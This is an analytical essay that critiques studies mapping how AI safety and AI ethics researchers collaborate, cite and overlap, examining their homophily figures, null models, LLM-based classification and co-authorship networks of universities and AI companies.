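Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues. Nine cover machine learning, AI or language processing, and the other three (AIES, FAccT and SaTML) specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field, and 11,831 papers matched at least one. They then used a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check whether each paper was mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

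The keywords alone matched too many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers with known subjects, the safety list matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the papers it should have excluded. The ethics list matched 80% of the ethics papers and 56% of those it should have excluded. Two annotators then checked 120 of Gemini's decisions. Roytburg and Miller report Cohen's kappas between 0.91 and 0.94, but these look like simple agreement rates. The annotators agreed with each other on 111 of the 120 papers, a rate of 0.925, which is exactly the kappa reported for them. The real kappas would be lower, though probably still high.

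Gemini also put each paper in a category, but Roytburg and Miller went back to the keywords to label the papers. A paper's score is

$$s = \frac{\text{safety keyword matches}}{\text{safety keyword matches} + \text{ethics keyword matches}}.$$

A paper that scores 1 is "pure" safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and one that scores anything in between is mixed. Authors get the same labels, based on the combined scores of their papers.

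| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| All authors | 9,634 (46.5%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 3,792 (18.3%) |
| Authors of two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Some of the keyword choices are odd. "Explainability" is a safety keyword, although Roytburg and Miller themselves describe making decisions understandable to the people affected as an aim of ethics research. Silva and Oduro count work on explaining narrow or deployed models as reliability research, not safety. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords also include "testing" and "validation". Any paper that contains the safety phrase "AI transparency" also contains the ethics keyword "transparency".

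The author network excludes everyone with only one paper, which removes 78% of authors. Of the remaining links, 83.1% join two authors from the same field. Roytburg and Miller call this level of homophily "the starkest evidence of the schism".

### Why co-authors tend to get the same label

The difficulty is that an author's label comes from their papers, and co-authors always share at least one paper. In an invented example, Adeyemi has written two safety papers, Costa two ethics papers, and Brandt one safety paper with Adeyemi and one ethics paper with Costa. Under the strict definition, Adeyemi is pure safety, Costa is pure ethics and Brandt is mixed. Now suppose Adeyemi and Costa write a paper together.

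| Subject of the joint paper | Adeyemi becomes | Costa becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Pure safety | Mixed |
| Ethics | Mixed | Pure ethics |
| Both | Mixed | Mixed |

Under strict labels, if a pure safety author and a pure ethics author write a paper together, at least one of them stops being pure, whatever the paper is about. Pure authors from the two fields can therefore never be linked, even if the fields collaborate constantly, and a study that kept only pure authors would always find homophily of 100%.

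The published figure is 83.1%, so it must rest on different labels. Roytburg and Miller write that these links join authors who focus exclusively on safety or ethics, but their other figures show that this cannot be right. They report that 73.5% of the links involving safety authors stay within safety, and 68.2% of those involving ethics authors stay within ethics. For every link between the fields, there must then be 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. If there are no other kinds of link, overall homophily is

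$$\frac{2.77 + 2.14}{2.77 + 2.14 + 1} = 0.831.$$

That matches the published figure. The same calculation reproduces, to within rounding, the overall figures that Roytburg and Miller give after removing the 100, 200, 300 or 400 best-connected authors. They must therefore have assigned every mixed author to either safety or ethics, and mixed authors make up just over half of the network. They do not explain how they did this, but the natural rule would be to check whether an author's papers contain more safety keywords or more ethics keywords. Every link between the fields must involve at least one of these mixed authors.

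Putting mixed authors on a side makes cross-links possible, but it does not remove the bias. Imagine a world in which authors have no preference at all, so that every paper is equally likely to be about safety or ethics, whoever writes it. Each author has two papers and shares one of them with a given co-author. A coin toss settles the label of anyone who has one paper of each kind. If the shared paper is about safety, each of the two co-authors has a 3/4 chance of the safety label, because half the time their other paper is also about safety, and the coin gives them the label in half of the remaining cases. The chance that their labels match is

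$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = 0.625.$$

Homophily would therefore be 62.5%, not the 50% one might expect. If the two had written both papers together, it would rise to 75%. If each had five papers and they shared only one, it would drop to about 57%, because a single paper would count for less.

Neither null model corrects for this, because shuffling the authors' labels and rewiring their links both break the connection between a label and the shared papers that helped produce it. In the imaginary world above, both models would give about 50%, and in a large network the 62.5% would look like a highly significant preference. The very low p-values that Roytburg and Miller report therefore don't show that authors prefer partners from their own field.

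The published figures imply that about 55% of the link ends belong to safety authors and 45% to ethics authors, so random links would join authors with the same label about 51% of the time. The observed share is 83.1%. Labelling probably doesn't account for all of the difference, but how much it does account for can't be determined from these figures.

A better test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together. That would bring homophily back down to 50% in the imaginary world. Another test would shuffle the labels of papers instead of authors, then recompute each author's label. Either test should be feasible, because Roytburg and Miller have released their code and filtered data.

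The same problem affects the result when Roytburg and Miller remove the best-connected authors. Homophily rises to 90.7% once 400 are gone, which they take as a sign that a few well-connected people link the fields. They may be right, but the remaining authors will mostly have fewer papers, so each shared paper has more influence on their labels, which would also raise homophily.

### A fairer measure in the same study

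Roytburg and Miller also built a network in which two papers are linked if they share an author. Each paper's label comes from its own keywords, so someone who writes one safety paper and one ethics paper links the two fields without changing either label. This avoids the circularity.

Homophily in this network is 71.2%, compared with about 52% if links were random, by the same calculation as before. Links between the fields make up the other 28.8%, which is about 0.6 times the 48% or so expected by chance. This is the best evidence in the study that the separation is real.

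A link in the shared-author network means that the same person worked on both papers, so the network mainly shows whether people stick to one subject. It is weaker evidence of whether safety specialists work with ethics specialists. Prolific authors also have a large influence on the network, because someone with 20 papers creates 190 links, while someone with two papers creates one.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that homophily is lower among papers than among authors because a few people who work in both fields make the literature look more connected than the researchers are. The labelling problem could explain the difference just as well, since it raises measured homophily among authors without changing it among papers.

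The number of mixed authors also suggests a milder divide than "schism" implies. If authors picked their subjects at random, the chance that someone with two papers would be mixed is

$$1 - 0.446^2 - 0.459^2 = 0.59,$$

and it would be higher for anyone with more papers. The actual share is 51%. Authors do specialise, then, but about half of those who published repeatedly had used the vocabulary of both fields, although stray keywords must account for some of them.

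### Steps between authors, and the people in the middle

Another way to measure separation is to count the steps between two authors. Co-authors are one step apart, and two people who share a co-author but have not written together are two steps apart. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% in networks with shuffled labels. They conclude that the path to collaboration between the fields is "structurally impeded".

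Their figures for pairs within each field make that hard to accept.

| Maximum steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, a typical ethics author can reach a larger share of safety authors than of fellow ethics authors. The average for pairs within a field is 19.3%, below the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller expected by chance. A gap between the fields cannot explain this shortfall.

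The 21.5% benchmark is probably too high. Shuffling labels among a fixed set of authors changes which pairs count as safety–ethics pairs, but not how many pairs can reach each other. With 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, the rates in the table imply that about 18.6% of all pairs can reach each other within five steps, so shuffling should give about 18.6% too. The figure is probably higher because the shuffling also assigned safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more co-authors. If so, the real shortfall is less than two percentage points rather than nearly five.

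Strict labels could produce much of even this smaller gap, because they put safety and ethics authors at least two steps apart by definition, which matters most over short distances. The table fits this explanation, since safety–ethics pairs are the least connected at three steps but not at five or seven. At seven steps they differ from the within-field average by only one percentage point, which is not statistically significant.

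Roytburg and Miller then asked how much the connection between the fields depends on a few people. They counted how many of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors ran through the best-connected 1% or 5% of authors. They repeated the count after removing the best-connected authors.

| Authors removed | Top 1%, real network | Top 1%, labels shuffled | Top 1%, links rewired | Top 5%, real network | Top 5%, labels shuffled | Top 5%, links rewired |
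|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the paths, but they would lie on 52.9% even if the safety and ethics labels were random, because a few prolific people are on most of the short paths between any two researchers in this network, whatever their fields. Only the difference of about five percentage points could be related to the division between safety and ethics. For the top 5%, the difference is less than two points. The abstract attributes more than 85% of bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the figures in the table are for authors.

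Roytburg and Miller's data don't support the claim that these connections are extremely fragile. They emphasise that the top 1% carry none of the paths once 100 authors are removed, but the top 1% is only about 46 people, who were presumably among those 100, and the figure is also 0.0% in both kinds of randomised network. For the top 5%, the table shows a smaller fall in the real network (from 88.1% to 50.8%) than in the rewired ones (from 77.0% to 18.3%), which contradicts their statement that connectivity falls far faster in the real network than in the null models.

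In the network of papers, people who publish on either AI safety or AI ethics tend to stay with that subject. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their results describe social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the fields without joint papers.

### How papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for signs of exchange between AI safety and AI ethics in 3,555 papers, roughly half from each field. They used a language model to score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration, based on the full text wherever it was available. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the two, and integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. They treat a score of 1 or 2 as low, which gives four possible combinations of high or low engagement and integration.

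They call a paper disengaged if it scores low on both engagement and integration. High engagement and low integration is radical confrontation, as when an ethics paper argues that talk of future existential threats hides the harm that existing systems do. Low engagement and high integration is compartmentalised coexistence, in which a paper deals with the concerns of both fields without discussing their disagreements. Critical bridging is a high score on both.

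| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer to the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Refer to it but are disengaged | 21% | 34% |
| Radical confrontation | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers are disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the scores don't show whether authors refused or just had no reason to bring the subject up. The model's instructions also set a demanding standard for engagement. An ethics paper about learning from human feedback gets the lowest score unless it discusses safety researchers' positions, and a passing citation gets only a 2, so authors could use a method from the other field, credit its inventors and still count as disengaged.

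The first row of the table is more useful for tracing ideas. It suggests that safety papers refer to ethics research more often than ethics papers refer to safety research (40% of papers compared with 25%). But these figures come from the model's yes-or-no answers, not a count of references, so one mention counts as much as fifty. The model also had to classify the other field's literature itself, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report no check on its answers. Most of the mentions they found were superficial.

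They checked the two scores by scoring 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer groups and 100 random papers from the disengaged group. Their agreement with the model was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its explanation and changed their own score if they found it justified, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62.

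The researchers had seen the model's reasoning before giving their final answers, so the higher figures are not an independent check. The original kappas better indicate how reliably two readers would apply these scales to borderline papers. Raw agreement would probably be much higher across the whole collection, since a paper that never mentions the other field is easy to score.

The 95.4% figure is therefore fairly reliable as a measure of what the model was asked to find. If 3% of the papers it classed as disengaged (about 100) belonged in other groups, the disengaged share would fall only to about 92.5%. But the three rarer groups contain just 163 papers in total, so they would grow by more than 60%, and comparisons among them could change considerably.

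Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright. The difference, based on 26 ethics papers and six safety papers, is statistically significant. Safety papers were more likely to combine the two fields' concerns, with or without discussing the fields' disagreements.

Some of the asymmetry may come from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the papers. Their ethics papers are the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted to safety alone, so they took 383 safety papers from an earlier systematic review and gathered 1,397 more from individual researchers and from 35 laboratories and other organisations. AIES and FAccT publish philosophers, lawyers and social scientists, who normally write papers arguing with rival positions, whereas the safety collection is heavily technical. The safety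 collection also excludes blog posts, so it misses any attacks on ethics research that safety researchers published on forums.

The safety collection is also broad. It includes Song and colleagues' 2023 paper on consistency models, which generate images quickly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the paper as an example under the risk of malicious deepfakes. Few people would call it safety research, and its authors had no particular reason to discuss AI ethics. Each such paper raises the share of safety papers that count as disengaged.

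The study's largest gap is that it doesn't compare safety and ethics with any other pair of fields. Nearly all papers on robot control would presumably count as disengaged from machine translation, but that wouldn't be evidence of a schism. Safety and ethics have more in common than those two subjects, so a fairer comparison would be with neighbouring fields, such as interpretability and robustness, or fairness and privacy. If 90% of interpretability papers were disengaged from robustness research, the study's 95.4% would look ordinary. Without such a figure, the study cannot show whether safety and ethics researchers ignore each other more than specialists usually do.

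### Where the two fields meet

Papers that engage with the other field often concern which values AI systems should serve. Reward modelling, a family of techniques that includes learning from human feedback, appears in 25% of the bridging papers and 38% of the confrontational ones, but in only 10% of the disengaged papers. Bridging papers often apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose preferences a chatbot should learn. Confrontational papers may question whether contested values can be combined into a single target.

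About 20% of the disengaged papers deal with robustness and resistance to attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers do. Robustness therefore has almost no visible ties to ethics, unlike reward learning, though both subfields stand out in maps of safety research.

The two fields also share more subjects than one would expect from these small numbers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled the risks and remedies that each paper discusses, and found overlaps in explaining systems' decisions, judging benchmarks, governing AI and handling changes in data. Some of the overlaps are small. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list malicious use as a growing concern in both fields, but they gave only seven ethics papers the label for jailbreaking and cyberattacks, compared with 843 for bias in automated decisions.

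The wording of safety and ethics papers has also become more similar over the years, mostly because the wording of safety papers has moved towards that of the typical ethics paper. This could mean the fields are converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may instead be making all scientific papers sound alike.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Of the 93, 77 identified with more than one research area, but technical researchers worked with people from other disciplines significantly less often than sociotechnical or governance researchers did. One interviewee thought that safety and ethics research use different methods but "the mental structure is the same", and described how hard it was to put the right experts in touch. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly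 through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which brings the two fields together, so their sample probably overrepresents people who work in both.

### Whether separation does harm

Roytburg and Miller think the separation matters because each field gives policymakers only part of the picture. In their view, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 largely neglects bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not address long-term catastrophic risks. They propose benchmarks that require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its restrictions and to treat different groups fairly, and conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together. They also want the fields to exchange methods, so that ethics researchers could use interpretability tools to audit systems for bias, and safety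 researchers could involve the public in deciding which values a system should follow.

A co-authorship network cannot show that separation causes harm. Cases where one field's remedy creates a problem for the other are better evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Weidinger and colleagues, who noted in 2021 that methods for making language models less toxic had biased them against marginalised groups. They also cite a 2021 proof by Ghazi and colleagues that making a learning system both robust and private is harder than making it only one of the two. A team that measures only toxicity, or only robustness, would not notice these problems.

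Silva and Oduro found that 55% of the papers that focused on race appeared at three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all the papers they studied. Safety researchers who read only papers from machine learning and language conferences would miss more than half of that work. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of the safety papers and 78% of the ethics papers, although part of that difference comes from how Silva and Oduro defined the two fields.

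Some of the separation reflects disagreement about priorities. Many ethics researchers argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent from people AI systems already harm. Safety researchers sometimes reply that extinction would make every other problem irrelevant, as the physicist Max Tegmark did in a 2023 interview that Silva and Oduro quote. Engineers also complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system. Writing papers together would not settle these disputes, and Roytburg and Miller don't try to.

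There is a reasonable case for keeping separate lines of inquiry. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on shared problems but do not propose merging the two communities or their moral outlooks. They think some of the disagreements are legitimate differences in values that a healthy field should preserve, and they accept that confrontation can expose assumptions each side takes for granted. They also acknowledge that, because they focus on problems the fields could share, they may undervalue confrontation or working apart when cooperation would weaken the governance of AI.

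Bo and colleagues heard a similar warning from an interviewee who wanted structured discussion between disciplines but said that nobody should expect fields to "flatten their differences completely". They add that attempts to unify research from above could let one group decide whose work counts. An interviewee complained that safety groups had the "money and presence" even at the IASEAI conference. In a merged field, the better-funded side might set the agenda.

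Specialisation also has advantages. Someone testing whether a vision system survives small changes to an image may gain little from an ethics co-author, and a sociologist interviewing people whose benefit claims were refused by an algorithm may not need a specialist in reward modelling. The argument for working together is much stronger when a safeguard could harm the people it is supposed to protect, as toxicity filters have done. Neither study compared safeguards designed by mixed teams with those designed by specialists alone, a comparison that would show whether joint work prevents such harm.

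## Universities and AI companies in a network of 200 safety papers

In *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), a LessWrong post, Anna Thieser and fellow doctoral students in social science at Columbia University used shared authorship to map the researchers and institutions behind 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They concluded that universities are the most central institutions in the network and that the leading AI companies are surprisingly insular. The map doesn't include citations, so it can't show where the researchers got their ideas.

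### A hand-picked canon

Thieser and her colleagues looked for the papers that practitioners treat as the field's canon. They started from landmark papers, followed discussions on X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and searched Google Scholar for work by prominent researchers. They then checked their selection against four reading lists: LessWrong's best posts on AI safety, CHAI's recommended materials, Boaz Barak's syllabus for a Harvard course, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. The 200 papers have 1,815 different authors from 363 institutions.

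That is about nine different authors per paper, compared with 3.2 in the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller collected. A paper with $n$ authors creates $n(n-1)/2$ links, so a few papers with very long author lists could dominate the map. To limit this, the students gave each link a weight of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$.

| | Three authors | Fifty authors |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 3 | 1,225 |
| Weight of each link | 0.71 | 0.14 |
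| Total weight of all links | 2.1 | 175 |

The fifty-author paper still counts for more than 80 times as much as the three-author one, compared with about 400 times without weights. The post attributes the formula to the network scientist Mark Newman, but his 2001 version divides by $n-1$ without taking the square root, which would reduce the ratio to about 17.

Over 95% of the authors belong to one connected component, in which a chain of co-authors joins any two people. Thieser and her colleagues take this as a sign of a densely connected community, but a connected network can be sparse. As few as 199 links between papers that share an author can join 200 papers. The students' selection method also makes such links likely, since a search for one prominent researcher's work can bring in several papers by that person.

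### Two kinds of centrality

The post ranks authors by betweenness centrality, this time based on the shortest chains of co-authors instead of citations. It ranks institutions by eigenvector centrality, which gives a high score to an institution whose partners also have high scores. If $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between institutions $i$ and $j$, the scores satisfy

$$x_i = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j,$$

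where $\lambda$ is the largest number for which the equations have a solution other than all zeros.

The two measures can give different results. In an invented network, four universities all work with one another. A company works with one of them, University P, and with two non-profits that have no other partners. All the links are equally strong.

| Institution | Partners | Pairs it lies between | Eigenvector score (highest = 1) |
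|---|---|---|---|
| University P | 4 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Each other university | 3 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Company | 3 | 9 | 0.41 |
| Each non-profit | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |

The company lies between as many pairs of institutions as University P does, and it has as many partners as each of the other three universities. Its eigenvector score is less than half of theirs because two of its partners are poorly connected.

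According to the post, people who listed different affiliations on different papers make up less than 10% of all authors but over 60% of those in the top quarter for betweenness. Those figures can't both refer to all 1,815 authors, because 60% of the top quarter would be about 272 people, and 10% of all authors is only about 181. Perhaps the students calculated the top quarter only among authors whose betweenness was above zero.

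The comparison also favours people with several papers. An author with only one paper in the corpus can't have changed affiliation between papers, and has zero betweenness because all of that person's co-authors are directly linked to one another. If 400 authors have two or more papers and 170 of them have changed affiliation, those 170 are about 9% of everyone in the corpus but 43% of the people who could have any betweenness. This could account for much of the gap between 10% and 60%. Comparing people who moved with people who didn't move but wrote the same number of papers would show how much moving matters.

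Most authors with several affiliations moved in mid-career, often between universities and companies, and relatively few were graduate students taking a first job outside academia. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the most advanced models, which may be one reason for these moves. People who move for that reason would link their old colleagues to their new ones.

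### Are the companies insular?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the three institutions that produced the most papers in the set of 200, but elite universities rank well above them in eigenvector centrality. According to the post, this suggests that the companies' research is more insular than that of universities and non-profits.

Academics and company researchers form distinct clusters on the map of authors, and large teams make companies look closed. If a paper has 48 authors from one company and two from universities, 1,128 of its 1,225 links between authors, or 92%, join two people at the company. Although the paper is a collaboration, it mostly adds links within the company's cluster.

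Team size can't explain the ranking of institutions, though. A paper written entirely within one company adds no links to that map. For joint papers, the strength of a link is

$$\ln(1 + ab),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of authors from the two institutions. Five authors from each give a strength of 3.3, while nine from one and one from the other give 2.3. But 48 company authors and a single professor give 3.9, so the formula favours companies with large teams. They rank below the universities anyway.

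Two explanations remain. The companies may be insular in the ordinary sense, writing many papers without outsiders, which would raise their output but not their centrality. Or they may have plenty of outside partners, such as small safety non-profits, that are not central themselves. The ranking alone doesn't show which is right. The share of each company's papers with an outside co-author would be more useful, and the students could calculate it from their data.

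The last column below gives a rough baseline for AI research as a whole. It is derived from the counts in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026), which used a language model to classify the affiliations on about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025.

| Year | Universities only | Companies only | Both | Share of company papers with a university co-author |
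|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,241 | 729 | 2,528 | 78% |
| 2025 | 18,335 | 2,594 | 7,441 | 74% |

The counts leave out papers with unclear affiliations, which were over a third of the total in 2025. On these figures, companies usually publish with academics, whereas only 29% of university papers in 2025 had a company co-author. Maganur and Kejriwal nevertheless conclude that collaboration is "still suppressed", because joint papers are rarer than they would be if authors teamed up at random. If a share $p$ of authors worked for companies and the rest for universities, the chance that a random team of $k$ people included both would be

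$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k.$$

When $p$ is 20%, this baseline is 48% for a team of three and 87% for a team of nine. Few fields could reach it, because people tend to write with colleagues at their own institution. The 74% is a more useful comparison. If, for example, only 40% of Anthropic's safety papers had a university co-author, the charge of insularity would be justified.

Google DeepMind, one of the three companies, may be fairly open to outside collaboration. It had an author on more than twice as many of the conference papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker as it led, so other institutions seem to have led most of the papers its staff worked on. But companies also publish a lot of research on their own websites, and that work may involve fewer outsiders. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began around 2022 to restrict what their staff could publish. Such restrictions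 could discourage joint projects or stop them from appearing as papers.

One commenter on the post pointed out that fellowship programmes such as MATS borrow mentors from other institutions, which might also help explain why universities look so central. For example, a doctoral student might spend a summer at MATS with a mentor from Anthropic. The map would then link Anthropic to the student's university if the student listed that university on the paper, or to a non-profit if the student listed MATS. Listing the university makes universities look more important than they were, but it doesn't make the company look any more closed. The students replied that they would check how common such cases are and look for a way to show them.

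### Objections to the corpus

Several commenters thought 200 papers were too few. One estimated that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that adding those listed by similar programmes would bring the total to between 400 and 500. Another suggested keeping the small corpus but repeating the analysis on a much larger, less selective one. The students agreed that this would be an important check and said they planned to do it eventually. They had considered using fixed criteria from the start, but worried that keywords would distort the results in such a fragmented field. Roytburg and Miller had trouble with keywords, which suggests that the worry was reasonable.

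A commenter, Josh L, wanted to see a citation network. He noted that about 5,000 papers on Google Scholar cite *Concrete Problems* alone, and that those relevant to safety still far outnumber the canon. Thieser replied that the team had seriously considered citations but couldn't find a convincing way to adjust for papers' age in such a fast-moving field. She added that a citation is more ambiguous than co-authorship, and that the study was about collaboration, not influence.

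Sorting the reference lists of these 200 papers by subfield would show which subfields they draw on. It would also avoid Thieser's main difficulty, because a paper's reference list stays the same as it ages, while the number of citations it receives changes. Some references would still be hard to interpret, as the two founding agendas' uses of Pearl showed.

The map also lacks a comparison with another field. Thieser said the team wanted one and had first considered another area of computer science or a technology with strong industry ties, such as the design of incentives for blockchains. She thought a comparison with research on making AI more capable would be more interesting but a weaker test of whether safety is unusual.

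The students planned to collect feedback for a month and then publish revised maps. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, an abstract for an August 2026 conference, seems to describe a later stage of the project. It combines a collaboration network with studies of safety experiments and job advertisements, and again finds that people with "hybrid credentials" connect universities with companies. It gives no new figures for the network.

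### A trading zone or a single community

Thieser and her colleagues think AI safety looks more like a "trading zone" than a unified field. The historian Peter Galison used the term for physicists and engineers who worked together without sharing the same outlook. In their view, universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while each stays independent. Thieser had already developed the idea with the sociologist Gil Eyal, using 168 job postings. According to a notice for their talk in Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), employers wanted people with both academic rigour and industry innovation, who could think independently and work well in teams.

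The main support for this in the network is an assortativity of 0.087. Assortativity is 0 if institutions link to their own type as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they link only to their own type. If chance would put half of the links within a type, 0.087 means that about 54% are. By the same calculation, safety and ethics papers in Roytburg and Miller's shared-author network score about 0.4, so universities and companies seem to work together much more readily than safety and ethics researchers do. However, the 0.087 leaves out papers written within a single institution, where insularity would be greatest. Co-authorship data also don't show whether money, computing power or legitimacy passed between institutions.

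*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives a very different picture. It describes a community that grew from the early 2000s around effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) and the study of existential risk. It examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls this study an ethnography and notes the risk that such a close-knit group will come to think alike. Ahmed also worked on a companion project about what people do when they work on alignment, according to a talk notice from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre.

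In an interview on episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*, Ahmed said that the AI safety community had created its own charities, non-profits and think tanks, and that members built quickly on forum papers that had not been peer-reviewed. Academic computer scientists took part, she said, but the subject was not mainstream among them. She said most of the people it attracted had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. This is one of the few descriptions of which fields safety researchers trained in, although it is based on her impression rather than a count.

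Universities can be central to the papers even if the AI safety community formed elsewhere, because an affiliation records where an author works, not who recruited, trained or paid them. Ahmed told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that the FTX Future Fund, a charity set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, sometimes paid for computer science professors to take time off teaching. Some of them saw the money as just another grant. A co-authorship map shows these professors as university authors and leaves out the funding.

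The two studies also used different sources. Ahmed and colleagues chose forums and prize competitions, where they were bound to find people working outside academic channels, while Thieser and her colleagues mapped papers. Academics have to write papers to advance their careers, but independent researchers often don't. Ahmed's team began work in 2022, and Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Many academics have since joined the field, and by 2026 only about a sixth of conference safety papers had a traceable tie to a safety organisation or funder. Ahmed's account therefore probably describes the field's origins better than its newest contributors.

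The accounts differ mainly over the people who connect institutions. Ahmed and colleagues stress that members of the community have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. If those members keep writing papers together, they will produce many links between different types of institution, and assortativity will be close to zero. A trading zone would produce the same pattern. Checking whether co-authors at different institutions had already met through a fellowship, a forum or a shared funder would help to tell the two apart. If most had, the network would look more like a single community spread across institutions than a trading zone.

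## Why the maps disagree and how far they can be trusted

The main maps of safety research differ in which papers they cover, what they call safety and what they measure.

| Map | Corpus | What counts as safety | What it measures | Main answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two founding agendas | 218 cited works | Each agenda's own list of problems | References | Statistics, reinforcement learning and control theory for one, logic and decision theory for the other |
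| CSET | 15,197 papers in eight clusters | Robustness, interpretability, reward learning | Citation clusters | Much of the work concerns image classifiers and robots |
| Kirchner and colleagues | 2,845 forum posts and papers | Work by alignment researchers | Similar wording | Roboticists write much of the work on agents, and theory is mostly on the forum |
| Juric and colleagues | Database records, 1985–2019 | Broad, with ethics and policy | Keywords | Interpretability contributed most to growth |
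| Mosbach and colleagues | 185,384 papers linked to two language conferences | Interpretability, whatever its purpose | Citations received | Papers on large language models cite interpretability most |
| The Tracker | 55,794 conference papers, 2,328 on safety | Mostly keeping advanced systems from acting against people's intentions | Topics and affiliations | Interpretability is the largest topic, and most growth came from outside safety organisations |
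| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 conference papers, 2,182 on safety | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | Topics | Three topics make up 72% of safety papers |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 conference papers | Broad, with robustness and explainability | Shared authors | Safety and ethics authors mostly work apart |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555 papers | Broad and mostly technical | Discussion of the other field | 95% of papers do not engage with it |
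| The Columbia students | 200 papers | What practitioners treat as the canon | Shared authors and institutions | Universities are the most central |

Only the two agendas' reference lists show which outside fields safety researchers draw on. Mosbach and colleagues also counted citations, but mainly to find out who uses interpretability research. The other maps cover subjects, authors or passing mentions, so many of their results differ without conflicting. For example, universities can be central to co-authorship while robotics dominates reward learning, because the first finding is about employers and the second is about subject matter. Maps conflict when they measure the same thing and get different results, and the largest conflict is over robustness.

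### Robustness at 40% and at 6%

CSET's three robustness clusters contain 6,154 of its 15,197 papers, or 40%. Silva and Oduro put only 127 of their 2,182 safety papers, or 6%, under adversarial robustness. Someone who saw only CSET's figure would expect a much closer link between safety research and computer vision than someone who saw only Silva and Oduro's.

Part of the gap comes from how the two studies sort papers. CSET covered only three areas, so each was bound to get a large share, while Silva and Oduro have 19 topics. Silva and Oduro also put attacks on language models under red-teaming, whereas CSET's clusters mix attacks with defences. Both studies cover robustness and interpretability, so comparing the ratio of the two avoids the first difference. Adding red-teaming to Silva and Oduro's robustness figure removes most of the second.

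| | Robustness papers per 100 on interpretability | The same, with red-teaming added |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | 123 | 123 (attacks already included) |
| The Tracker | 45 | 89 |
| Silva and Oduro | 17 | 72 |

Adding red-teaming closes about half of the gap between Silva and Oduro's figure and CSET's. The difference in dates explains some of the rest. CSET's clusters date from before August 2021 and have since been replaced in a rebuild, while most of Silva and Oduro's safety papers are from 2024 and 2025, when researchers had chatbots to study.

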